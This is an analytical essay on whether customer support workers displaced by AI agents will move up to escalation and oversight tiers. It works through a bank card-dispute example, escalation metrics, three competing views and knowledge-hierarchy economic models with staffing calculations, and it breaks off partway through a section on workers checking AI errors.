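# Whether Moving Workers Up to Escalation Tiers Survives More Capable AI Agents

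## How support tiers and escalation work

Customer support departments divide their work into tiers. Tier 1 takes every case first and passes up those it cannot resolve or is not allowed to. As companies put AI into tier 1, managers and vendors have promised that software will take the routine cases and that the workers who used to handle them will move up to the difficult ones. *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, a case study by Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models, credits the support product Fin with letting human staff "focus on more complex queries". Eric Keller, an analyst at the research firm Gartner (2026), urged managers to consider moving people into "roles that AI cannot replace and that customers value most", and 85% of the service leaders in the firm's survey were already adding duties to frontline jobs.

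How long such a promise can hold depends a good deal on why cases escalate, which is easiest to see by following a single case.

### One case through the tiers

Suppose a customer of a US bank loses a wallet containing a debit card, and two days later finds a $700 shop payment on the account that they don't recognize. The bank and its internal limits are invented, but the legal rules on the dispute are real.

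The customer starts with a chatbot. NatWest International's *Meet Cora, your AI Assistant* lists reporting a debit card lost or stolen, ordering a new one, querying a transaction and passing the customer to a colleague among the chatbot's functions. Software can handle more of the lost-card half of the case than that. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems in a simulated bank, and one of its test conversations concerns a lost wallet. The system looked up the bank's procedures, checked the customer's identity and froze two debit cards. It then noticed a credit card on file, asked whether that had been in the wallet too, and ordered a replacement when the customer said it had. When the customer gave up the search, the system cancelled both debit cards and ordered a new one for the first account, since the bank's rules imposed a 48-hour wait on the second. Almost every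 step followed from a written rule, including the identity check, which requires the customer to correctly give two of four facts (date of birth, email, phone number, address).

So the chatbot in the example is allowed to freeze, cancel and replace the card and to explain what the $700 payment was, but it is not allowed to decide whether the customer made the payment. Real banks divide the work in a similar way. In first direct's *Digital support for your everyday banking*, for example, the chatbot explains an unfamiliar payment, and if the customer did not authorize it, the chatbot and staff "work together to dispute this".

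The case now reaches a tier-1 worker. Much of this worker's job also consists of following rules. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe support workers on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao who follow standard procedures laid out as decision trees, with set responses for common situations. At the bank, the tier-1 worker takes down the customer's account of events and must open a dispute. As Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, a phone call is enough to start the process under Regulation E, the US federal rule that governs disputed electronic payments. The bank may not make the customer go to the shop or the police first.

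Workers can choose how long to keep trying before they transfer a customer. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model tier 1 as a gatekeeper who works through an ordered list of possible solutions. After each failed attempt, the gatekeeper can try the next one, make a "warm" transfer (staying on to brief the expert) or make a "cold" one (dropping the customer into the next queue). Customers in their survey preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. According to an article published by ICMI, a trade body for contact centers, managers at a midsize bank looked at transfer rates in late 2017 and found what they considered high variation between workers, especially on requests about online banking access. The bank's experience prompted *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, a study that combines a mathematical model of the transfer decision with experiments.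 Participants facing monetary penalties transferred fewer customers than the model predicted, so the number of cases escalated depends partly on how a company pays its front-line workers.

A disputes specialist then takes over and decides whether the customer authorized the payment. By law, the bank has 10 business days to investigate. For a debit card payment made in a shop, it can take up to 90 calendar days, but only if it returns the disputed money to the account in the meantime, holding back at most $50. The specialist looks at the account's recent history and at where the shop is relative to the customer's home and usual spending area. The bank has the burden of proof, so if the specialist cannot establish that the customer authorized the payment, the bank must treat it as unauthorized and correct it, though the customer may have to bear a limited part of the loss. If the bank refuses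 the claim, it must explain why in writing.

Say the specialist finds that the customer authorized the payment, and the customer calls back angry. Benton notes that a bank that has investigated properly generally owes nothing more on the same claim, except for errors the customer raises after receiving documents they requested. Anything further is goodwill, which only a supervisor may grant at this bank. The supervisor can refund part of the $700 to keep a customer of twenty years, or ask a second specialist to review the claim again.

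The legal duties in this case specify what the bank must find out and by when, but the bank decides which rank of employee does the work.

The case moved up from tier 1 because the worker lacked the records and training to judge the payment. It moved up again because the specialist, who could probably have judged the goodwill refund, lacked the authority to give it. The difference matters for the promise of moving workers up to escalation tiers, because a more capable AI system directly removes the first kind of obstacle, but the second remains until someone at the bank or a regulator changes the permission.

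### Counting escalations

Escalation means passing a case from an AI agent or a tier-1 worker to a person in an upper tier. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that reach an upper tier. Handle time is the working time a person spends on one case, which can be much shorter than the conversation. In Wang and colleagues' Taobao data, the average chat lasted about 462 seconds, but workers handled roughly three chats at once and spent only about 248 seconds actively working on each.

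Two kinds of AI change these numbers in different ways. An AI assistant suggests replies to a worker, who decides what to send. An AI agent talks to the customer and acts in company systems itself. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes how Taobao's assistant in early 2024 summarized the customer's problem and drafted a solution for the worker. Within months, Taobao was trying out an agent that dealt with customers directly. An assistant shortens handle time but leaves the tiers as they were, since a worker still takes every case. An agent replaces the worker in tier 1, so everyone it passes cases to is by definition in an upper tier.

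A worker can therefore "move up" without a promotion, at the same desk and on the same pay, because the easy cases no longer reach them.

Assistants are still the more common of the two. Roland Berger's *AI in customer service* (2026) surveyed more than 550 senior decision-makers. It found that the main uses of AI in the field were tools for assisting workers, conversational interfaces and automated status updates, and that service automated from start to finish remained limited in scale.

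### Resolving cases and overseeing agents

"Moving up" can mean either of two jobs, and people who promise it rarely specify which. In one, the worker resolves hard cases, as the disputes specialist does. The other is an oversight role, in which the worker watches, checks or corrects AI agents instead of resolving cases personally. Wang and colleagues divide the oversight of Alibaba's agent into monitoring, where the worker follows live chats on a screen, and intervention, where the worker takes over a chat and finishes it.

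These jobs are hard to separate in practice. A worker who intervenes ends up resolving a case that someone else's conversation has already shaped. Software can also ask a person for a decision without giving up the conversation. Perrott's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* lists a setting by which the agent asks a person for input. It is hard to say which job a disputes specialist is doing if they spend the day answering such requests.

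Demand for resolvers depends on how many cases the agents fail at or aren't allowed to decide, while demand for overseers depends on how much checking a company wants per agent. That amount could stay high for a while even if the agents seldom fail, or it could collapse once managers trust them. A resolver has to find the answer, whereas an overseer has to notice that an answer is wrong, perhaps while following several chats at once. A company can split the jobs between two groups of workers or have the same people do both, as Alibaba did.

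Other trades with tiers mix the two in their own proportions:

- On an IT help desk, a chatbot or junior technician resets passwords and engineers take the faults that remain, which is mostly resolving.
- In insurance claims, software can settle small, clear claims and refer large or doubtful ones to an adjuster, who resolves them.
- In medical image reading, software marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist confirms or overrules the marks, which is closer to overseeing.

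### What sends a case to a person

An AI agent may conclude that it cannot help. In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, the agent is instructed to offer a transfer only when it is sure that neither its policy nor the knowledge base leaves it any action to take, and to ask the customer before transferring. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends a cruder safeguard, a cap on failed attempts, after which the case goes to a person whatever the agent concludes. The cap is useful because an agent that has misunderstood the customer may also misjudge how well it is doing.

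A second program can monitor the agent's chats. Alibaba's algorithm flags chats in which the customer's problem exceeds the agent's abilities and, separately, chats in which the customer shows frustration or doubt. Workers can also step in on their own judgment before the algorithm reacts. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines what workers might notice that software misses. A person talking to a customer can draw out "soft" information that never enters the company's data. But the company cannot verify that information, so it cannot tell a well-judged transfer from one the worker made for convenience. Giving the routing decision to an algorithm prevents transfers made for convenience but also loses the soft information.

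Companies differ in how they treat a customer's request for a person. Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*, a guide by the company's head of customer support, Declan Ivory, describes an agent that hands over automatically when a customer clearly asks. If the agent in the simulated bank can deal with the problem, it must first try to help, and may transfer the customer only after the fourth request. Neither policy depends on how hard the case is. Ivory also reports that most customers accept a person when the agent offers one, even when the agent could have solved the problem.

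The last route is a rule that reserves a decision for people however capable the agent is. Fin's customers can write such rules around order value or a customer's VIP status, and Ivory suggests reserving medical, legal and financial advice. OpenAI includes cancelled orders, large refunds and payments, but only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". These rules can be temporary. When its prices were changing often, Fin sent all its own billing questions to human staff, then returned them to its agent after improving the material the agent drew on. Ivory advises keeping a list of reserved topics with a date for reconsidering each one.

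The escalation rate is a poor measure of how much work is beyond AI. Two companies with the same agent and the same customers could report very different rates if one hands customers over at their first request and the other at their fourth. A falling rate may mean that the agent improved or that a manager tightened the rules. Fin recommends having staff mark whether each case they received needed a person, which is a better measure, but companies do not usually publish these figures.

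### Three claims inside the promise

To say that workers will move up is to make three claims at once, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

One is that people remain better than AI at the work above the line. "Better" has to cover cost and speed as well as accuracy, and it has to hold against future agents too, since the line moves each time a company widens what its agent may do. Resolving and overseeing have to be judged separately, because people might stop being better at investigating disputed payments but remain better at catching the occasional investigation that went wrong, or the reverse. Where decisions are reserved for people, a rule can also keep a person in the job after they have stopped being better at it. The bank could go on requiring a supervisor's signature on goodwill refunds for years after an agent could have set the amounts just as sensibly.

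There also has to be enough of this work. For the resolving job, hours of upper-tier work equal the number of cases times the escalation rate times the average handle time. A support department with 100,000 cases a month, an escalation rate of 30% and a handle time of 10 minutes needs 5,000 hours a month. If a better agent escalates only 15% of cases, but those cases are harder and take 16 minutes each, the department needs 4,000 hours, so halving the escalation rate cuts the hours by a fifth. To keep the hours level, handle time would have to reach 20 minutes, or cheaper service would have to draw in more cases. The formula leaves out oversight, where the hours depend on how many conversations one worker can watch.

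The remaining claim is that workers who lose their routine cases can do the work that is left. A tier-1 worker at the bank knows the card-replacement procedure and how to calm a caller. The disputes specialist reads transaction records and reaches a finding that the bank may have to defend, and the bank bears the burden of proof. Only some tier-1 workers will learn to do that, and a manager in a hurry may prefer to hire people who already can. The upper tiers could then be as busy as promised but employ few of the original workers.

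## Three views on whether the upper tiers stay human

Few people in this debate doubt that software will take most routine support cases, but they disagree about escalated cases in roughly three ways. On the judgment view, difficult cases stay with people, and workers who can handle them become more valuable. On the moving-line view, "difficult" only describes what AI can't do yet, so AI will take over the upper tiers next. On the thin-layer view, some people keep their jobs however good AI gets, because the law requires a person or customers want one, but there are far fewer of these jobs than displaced workers.

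Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. David Autor, an MIT economist whose work provides the best case for the judgment view, has also contributed to the thin-layer view. So has OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who is better known for the moving-line view.

### The judgment view

Among advisers to support managers, Gartner's analysts hold this view most openly. In June, Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2027 half of the organizations that expected to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon the plan, and its analyst Kathy Ross called the human touch "irreplaceable in many interactions". In September, Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different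 job titles. At the end of March, Gartner (2026) predicted that over half of service organizations would double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent reduction in staff.

If these forecasts came true, some would be much stronger evidence than others. A Fortune 500 company that kept twenty people for millions of customers would satisfy the September forecast, so holders of the other two views can accept it. The rehiring forecast could come true just because business picked up, which would be little evidence about the limits of AI, since Ross says in the same release that broader economic conditions, and not automation alone, influenced most recent cuts. The forecast of abandoned plans is the best test of the four, but it isn't clearly on course. By April 2026, 31% of the service leaders Gartner surveyed had made AI-driven frontline layoffs or planned to make them by the first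 quarter of 2027.

Gartner's analysts also seem to differ on how long the human advantage will last. Emily Potosky said in the February release that AI "simply isn't mature enough to fully replace the expertise, empathy, and judgment" of human agents, and that relying on it alone "right now" was premature. Her statements are consistent with expecting AI to keep taking over work from human agents.

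Companies that redeploy staff are acting on the judgment view, whatever their managers expect by 2030. Gartner (2025) found in an October 2025 survey that 42% of organizations were hiring for new AI-focused positions. But companies often cut headcount while they redeploy staff. Gartner results republished by index.vn show that 63% of service leaders were letting frontline numbers fall through attrition while moving the remaining workers toward "higher-value responsibilities".

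A stronger argument comes from labor economics. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) begins with two office jobs that seemed equally likely to disappear when computers arrived. Over the next four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13%, and their employment rose by 175%. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic but left them the complicated reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, it took over the tracking and pricing that used to need training, leaving mostly counting and stocking, which many more people could do.

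The two researchers then looked for the same pattern in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how specialized the words in its description are. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to shrink because fewer people qualified.

Routine support cases look a lot like the accounting clerk's filing. If AI agents take them, a bank's disputes specialist spends the whole day on payments that are hard to judge, and the bank has to pay for someone who can judge them. In a January interview that the blog Conversable Economist (2026) excerpted, Autor described expert work as decision making "where the stakes are high and there's not usually one correct answer". Deciding whether to give a goodwill refund to an angry customer of twenty years fits that description. On the podcast 3 Takeaways,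 he said he hoped training and AI-built tools could move more people into a "more judgment intensive set of activities".

The comparison works less well for the tier-1 worker. Autor and Thompson note that the same task can be expert in one job and inexpert in another. In their example, automating basic coding frees senior engineers for design work but takes away the main skill junior engineers had to offer. Similarly, knowledge of the bank's procedures is background to a disputes specialist, but it is most of what a tier-1 worker knows that the customer doesn't. A manager who cites Autor in support of moving everyone up leaves out the finding that automating the simpler tasks in an occupation "winnows out less expert workers".

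Autor and Thompson also give up the traditional reason for thinking that judgment is safe from automation. That reason is Polanyi's paradox, named after Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Programmers could not automate a skill that nobody could put into rules, such as recognizing a friend's face in a baby photograph. Modern AI learns from examples instead of rules, so Autor and Thompson think it has arguably overcome the paradox. The judgment view therefore has to rest either on high stakes and contested answers or on cost.

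Cost gives this view some support. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson on businesses that set out to automate fully and then find "that it's just too expensive to do that". *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reports a Gartner forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, which is more than many offshore workers serving consumers cost today. Altman, however, said in 2025 that the price of a unit of AI had dropped more than tenfold in each of the previous five years and looked set to keep dropping. Both can be right only if agents use far more computing per case or vendors keep most of the savings. The cost argument may not hold through the decade, and it supports keeping cheap human labor in tier 1 at least as well as it supports keeping expert labor in the tiers above.

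If the judgment view is right, human cases will get longer and harder over the next two or three years, and the people who handle them will be paid better. If escalation rates fall but the remaining cases take no longer, that would count against the view, because agents would then be taking the hard cases along with the easy ones. Flat pay in the upper tiers of companies whose agents have taken over tier 1 would also count against it, since the view holds that scarce expertise earns more.

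### The moving-line view

Altman gave the best-known statement of this view at a conference in July 2025, when Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked him in which areas AI would destroy and create jobs. Altman said some areas were "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his example. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he described a bot that needs no phone tree, makes no transfers, and "can do everything that any customer support agent at that company could do". If no call needs a transfer, workers have no upper tier to move up to.

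The view that AI agents can handle every support case was wrong for most companies in 2025 and still is. Even the best resolution rate that Fin's vendor advertises, 86%, leaves about one case in seven unresolved. The view has held up better as a forecast, since nobody has yet found a type of support case on which agents have stopped improving.

Altman also argues against the oversight role. He told the same audience that after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a person choosing among the machine's suggestions played better than either alone. That lasted "two months, three months", he said, and then the person "only made it worse" because they didn't understand what the machine was doing. His timing is off, since teams of people and computers were still winning open tournaments in 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory. But Autor and Thompson use the same example and write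 that "a similar trajectory may now be unfolding in customer service roles".

By May 2026 Altman sounded less worried about job losses. He told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now" (TechRadar, *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*). He also admitted he had underestimated the "human part" of employment, according to Small (2026) in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*. He told CNBC that, among the companies he knows, those that have adopted AI most are also hiring most (Outlook Business, *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*).

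Sellers reads this as a reversal of the customer support prediction, but it looks like a smaller change. Altman was talking about how quickly office jobs disappear, and a company can be slow to cut jobs that an AI could already do. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that three months earlier he expected AI to do his own job better than he does, which sets no upper limit on the tiers AI may take over. AI companies also disagree with each other. In the same week as Altman's cheerful remarks, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican of "a real possibility" that AI will displace labor "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

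The forecasters who now make the strongest case for a moving line hardly mention support bots. They argue from research. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, explained why he had changed his mind:

1. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
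2. AI research is full of checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Patel therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.
3. Automated researchers would then pack so much progress into a single year that by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

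"Every field" includes investigating disputed card payments and calming the people who made them.

In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) conceded to skeptics that today's models are worse than humans at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". So his case for AI in the upper tiers rests on what automated research will produce, and the present quality of support agents matters little to it.

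Other forecasters who take full automation seriously disagree widely about when it could happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than even odds that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A support worker who is forty today would be retraining for a job that lasts a year on Kokotajlo's date, or until age fifty-four on Erdil's. Autor and Thompson wrote in April 2026 that they were "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 would have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040.

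Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, raise the objection that bears most directly on support. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the chasm persists, the outlook for the upper tiers depends on whether their work is open-ended or easy to verify.

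Much of tier 1 work can be verified. Anyone with access to the bank's records can see whether an agent cancelled the right two cards. The $700 payment is harder to check because the bank may never learn whether the customer authorized it. The bank's files on thousands of past disputes record what specialists decided, which may differ from what happened, so an agent trained on them would also learn the specialists' mistakes. Goodwill refunds fall between these cases. The bank can check a year later whether the customer stayed, and although that measure is slow and noisy, an AI system could learn from it.

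However, AI can still improve at open-ended tasks while the gap widens. Patel points out that GPT-6 does practically everything far better than GPT-3 did, although developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems. He could be right that progress spills over, while Kapoor and colleagues are right that the gap is growing. A disputes specialist's job depends on how good AI gets at disputes, so AI's faster progress in mathematics does not protect it.

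Second, Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organizational change, more than capability, sets the pace at which AI transforms society. Two of them had already made this case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, the upper tiers would stay human for longer, but not necessarily forever. The three also criticize people who treat existing professions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them.

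The moving-line view predicts that escalation rates will keep falling and that agents will soon take over the duties companies are now giving to redeployed workers. If Patel's dates are right, the last technical reason for a human upper tier will disappear by 2030. If agents kept improving at mathematics and code through 2028 but the share of support cases they failed at stopped falling, that would count against this view. The share would have to exclude cases that go to a person because of a rule or a customer's request.

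### The thin-layer view

Few people campaign for this view, and some of its best statements come from people known for other positions. Altman declared customer support gone at the Federal Reserve, then said minutes later that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that "I really do want a human doctor". He asked whether anyone in the room would rather have ChatGPT alone, "even though you know it's better", and concluded that medicine would carry on largely as before. IT-Online quotes Gartner's Ross telling service leaders to expect "fewer human agents, but not completely agentless organisations".

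The strength of the thin-layer view is that it could hold however capable AI becomes. The judgment view depends on AI capability stalling somewhere short of the upper tiers, while the moving-line view depends on it not stalling there. In the lost-wallet case, a better model would not change the bank's rule on who may grant a refund or the federal burden of proof. Companies may also want a named person to answer for a decision that goes badly, however rarely that happens.

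But Altman's doctor example needs further argument before it applies to customer support, because he said of support bots that it "doesn't bother me, at all" to be talking to an AI. Many customers who want a card replaced may feel the same way. Someone whose insurer has refused a claim or whose bank has frozen their account is more like the patient. The size of the thin human layer depends partly on how many cases are like these.

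The view also rests on the number of hours of work left for people. Suppose again that a department has 100,000 cases a month, and that people once handled all of them in an average of eight minutes each, or about 13,300 hours in total. If agents come to resolve all but 5% of cases and the rest take people twenty minutes each, the human work falls to about 1,700 hours, an eighth of the old total. To keep everyone busy, each remaining case would have to take two hours and forty minutes. Oversight would add some hours, but it would have to add more than 11,000 a month to close that gap.

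Autor and Thompson write that new expertise "typically benefits different workers" from those whose expertise has become obsolete, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. In his January interview, Autor said that most people won't make such a move in mid-career because of the education it takes. His examples, such as a food service worker becoming a lawyer, are much longer jumps than the one from tier 1 to the disputes desk, so his point applies only partly to a bank that trains its own staff. He doesn't expect mass unemployment. He thinks the United States is running out of workers, but he worries that people will lose the value of what they know. A displaced support worker may well find a job, then, though probably not the one they were promised.

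Holders of this view expect that in 2028 nearly every large company will still have people customers can reach, but fewer of them relative to the volume of cases, mostly because companies don't replace those who leave. If big companies closed their human channels altogether and neither regulators nor customers penalized them, then accountability and customer preference were weaker than holders of this view think. If upper tiers took in most of the former tier-1 staff, their arithmetic was wrong. The analyst firm Cavell, whose figures Sellers reports, expects the number of human contact-center agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. That would leave far fewer displaced workers to absorb, though Cavell also estimates that automation will prevent the creation of about 1.9 million more jobs.

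### Where the views part

The three views disagree on five points, and evidence on one of them doesn't settle the others.

1. How hard the remaining work is for AI. Holders of the judgment view think that escalated cases are hard for a lasting reason, and holders of the moving-line view think that they are merely hard for current models. The rate at which agents improve on long and messy cases bears on this more than their score at any one date.
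2. Whether people add value there. This is a separate matter from how good the agents are. An agent could make frequent mistakes that its human checkers fail to notice, or it could beat people on average and still need them to catch a rare disaster. Altman's chess story is a claim about this point.
3. Whether workers can acquire the skill. The promise of moving up takes this for granted. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships and similar arrangements to replace the entry-level work that used to teach people, provided the expertise is worth enough, but they also observe that firms can't all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else.
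4. Whether law and preference hold regardless of capability. The thin-layer view depends on this. A right that legislators gave to customers is harder to remove than a company's own temporary rule.
5. How many jobs remain. The answer depends partly on the other four points and partly on demand. Altman expects the world to want a hundred times more software, so that programmers who are ten times as productive still have plenty to do. Support may not work like that. Cheaper service would bring in some questions that customers now don't bother to ask, but most people contact a bank because something has gone wrong, and a better agent does not make them lose their wallets more often.

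## What models of problem-solving hierarchies predict

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, showed why tiers make sense in organizations that work like a support department when it is costly to match a problem with someone who can solve it. Sending every case to an expert would waste the expert's time on easy ones, so it is cheaper to have workers learn the common or easy problems and try every case first, and to keep specialists for the exceptions. Economists call this a knowledge hierarchy.

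Others have since added AI to the model. In these versions, whether workers move up depends on a few assumptions, not all of which hold in support departments.

### How many cases one specialist can back up

Problems in the model vary in difficulty. A worker with knowledge z can solve every problem up to difficulty z, which is a share F(z) of all problems. The worker passes the remaining share, 1 − F(z), to a specialist, whom economists call a solver. The solver spends h times as long on each of these problems as a worker spends on one problem.

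If a solver backs up n workers, then in the time each worker handles one problem, the solver receives n(1 − F(z)) of them and spends h × n × (1 − F(z)) on them. The solver is fully busy when this equals 1, so the number of workers one solver can support is

n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z)))

If workers solve 80% of problems and a request for help takes half as long as a normal problem, one solver can support ten workers. If they solve 90%, one solver can support twenty.

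The formula stays the same when AI agents fill the first tier and their z rises, because the solvers' work doesn't depend on who failed at the problem. Each time the agents' failure rate halves, so does the solvers' work. Raising the agents' success rate from 98% to 99% therefore removes half of the remaining work, just as raising it from 60% to 80% does.

As before, longer cases (a higher h) or more of them could offset this. In practice, h is already higher than in most of these models, because a specialist in an upper tier usually takes over the whole case, while the solver in the models tells the worker the answer and the worker finishes the job.

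### An illustrative staffing calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a support department receives 100,000 cases a month. Tier-1 workers spend 12 minutes on each case and escalate 20% of them, and upper-tier workers spend 30 minutes on each escalated case. Each person works 130 hours a month. Tier 1 then needs 20,000 hours, or 154 people, and the upper tier needs 10,000 hours, or 77 people.

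| First tier | Share escalated | Minutes per escalated case | Upper-tier workers needed | Monthly cases needed to employ 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 people | 20% | 30 | 77 | 100,000 |
| AI agents | 20% | 30 | 77 | 100,000 |
| AI agents | 5% | 45 | 29 | 267,000 |
| AI agents | 1% | 60 | 8 | 1,000,000 |

If AI agents replace the tier-1 workers and escalate at the same rate, the upper tier still needs 77 people. No new positions open, so the 154 displaced workers can move up only when a specialist leaves. If a fifth of the specialists left each year, about 15 positions would open annually.

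At lower escalation rates, the department needs fewer specialists than it already has, even though each case takes longer. To keep 77 people busy on 1% of cases, each of those cases would have to take ten hours.

The 154 tier-1 workers do better if the AI is worse at the job than they are. Suppose the agents fail at 40% of cases, and a tier-1 worker would have solved half of those in 12 minutes each. That leaves 14,000 hours of work for people, enough for 108 of them. This creates 31 jobs above the AI, but the workers who fill them handle the same cases as before. Those jobs last only until the agents can solve the cases an ordinary tier-1 worker can.

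The calculation doesn't account for oversight or for the hours of the day when specialists are needed. Keeping one seat staffed around the clock takes about 730 hours a month, or nearly six people, so a bank with a night line would probably keep more than eight specialists.

### When AI pushes people up and when it pushes them down

The staffing example changes only the AI, but companies reorganize when one kind of work becomes cheap. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models that reorganization.

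People in their model differ in knowledge, measured from 0 to 1 as the share of problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers who handle routine problems, the more knowledgeable become solvers, and some may work alone. Companies can also rent AI agents, which all have the same knowledge and can do any of these jobs.

If the agents are about as capable as the existing workers, routine work becomes cheap. Companies want more solvers to support this cheap labor, so the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. If the agents are about as capable as the existing solvers, expert help becomes cheap. Companies want more workers who can use it, so the least knowledgeable solvers move down to routine work.

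The size of these shifts can be large. Ide and Talamàs draw their charts for a population whose knowledge is spread evenly and for requests that take half of a worker's time per problem. With those values, their equations give the following:

- Without AI, about 24% of people are solvers.
- With agents that solve 42.5% of problems, about 47% are solvers.
- With agents that solve 85%, only 15% are.

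So the same technology can first move workers up and later reverse that move. Even in the favorable case, only about three in ten former routine workers become solvers, and they are the ones who already knew the most. Those who stay in routine work get worse help, because the best solvers now back up the AI.

Pay follows a similar pattern. The most knowledgeable people gain from agents of either kind, as long as the agents can't solve everything. The least knowledgeable lose if the agents have little knowledge, because they compete with the agents for routine work, but they gain once the agents have enough knowledge to provide cheap expert help. People whose knowledge is about equal to the AI's always lose. In support, tier-1 workers would therefore lose pay first and disputes specialists later.

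Ide and Talamàs cite some anecdotal evidence for the first stage. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who handle mergers reported that automated document review had let junior lawyers spend more time on clients and legal analysis. In investment banks, however, researchers found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks they used to share. Both examples come from outside support work.

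The results change if the AI is only an assistant. The least knowledgeable people then gain the most, because the AI doesn't compete with them for routine work. The most knowledgeable people are better off with AI that works alone, because it can do routine work for them. Total output is also higher with AI that works alone than with an assistant.

### What happens if the work is limited

Nobody becomes unemployed in this model because Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and AI can do together. That may be fair for a whole economy, but it fits a support department badly, since the department can only handle the cases customers bring.

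Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers a case with a fixed number of problems and enough computing power for AI to attempt all of them. If the AI can work alone, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their work. People who know more stay on as solvers, and their number shrinks as the AI improves. The table above shows a small version of this case.

If every problem needs a person at some point, for judgment, accountability or a physical act, the outcome is nearly the opposite. Human time then limits output, so everyone has work and all the income goes to people. Wages move closer together, because deep knowledge adds less when AI supplies most of it. Garicano gives the example of radiology, where AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but radiologists' pay and the demand for them have since reached record highs. He attributes this to the variety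 of real cases and to liability, which keep a person involved in each one.

Garicano has since tried to identify which jobs will stay in this second group. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarizes a talk in which he compared AI that still needs a human to cruise control, and AI that can work alone to self-driving. It is harder for AI to work alone in "messy" jobs, which combine several tasks or depend on relationships. Radiologists, for example, also talk to patients and consult surgeons. He thinks the greater danger to workers is that companies will separate such tasks and give them to AI one at a time.

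Tiered support has already done much of this separation. A company that sorts cases by difficulty, writes procedures for the easy ones and assigns them to separate workers has prepared tier 1 for an AI agent. Work in the upper tiers is harder to separate. A disputes specialist reads records, questions the customer and writes a finding, and it may be hard to do one of these well without the others. But a company could split that job too, for example by having an agent gather the records and draft the finding.

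The models may also be too pessimistic because they rank everyone, including the AI, on a single scale, so a person who ranks below the AI has nothing to add. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead gives people and AI two kinds of knowledge each, so together they can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. For example, an agent might know every rule on disputed payments while a specialist is better at telling when a customer's story has changed. This gives people a reason to stay in the upper tiers even when the agent resolves more cases than they do, but only while the agent remains weak at something that matters.

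### Who checks the AI

Real agents sometimes give wrong answers that look right, whereas the AI in the models so far either solves a problem or passes it on. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models these errors. In the version closest to replacing tier 1, AI takes the easiest tasks and workers check everything it does, but they can only check what they understand. As the AI takes on harder tasks, the company therefore hires fewer workers but wants each of them to know more, and these workers pass fewer problems up to experts.

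One can calculate the effects with the values the researchers use for one of their charts. Checking an AI answer takes 40% as long as doing the task, redoing a wrong one takes 80% as long, and a question to an expert takes half as long. Suppose the AI gets one answer in ten wrong. If the AI takes over the easiest 30% of tasks, the company needs 16% fewer workers and 13% fewer experts. If it takes over the easiest 90%, the company needs 47% fewer workers and 83% fewer experts.

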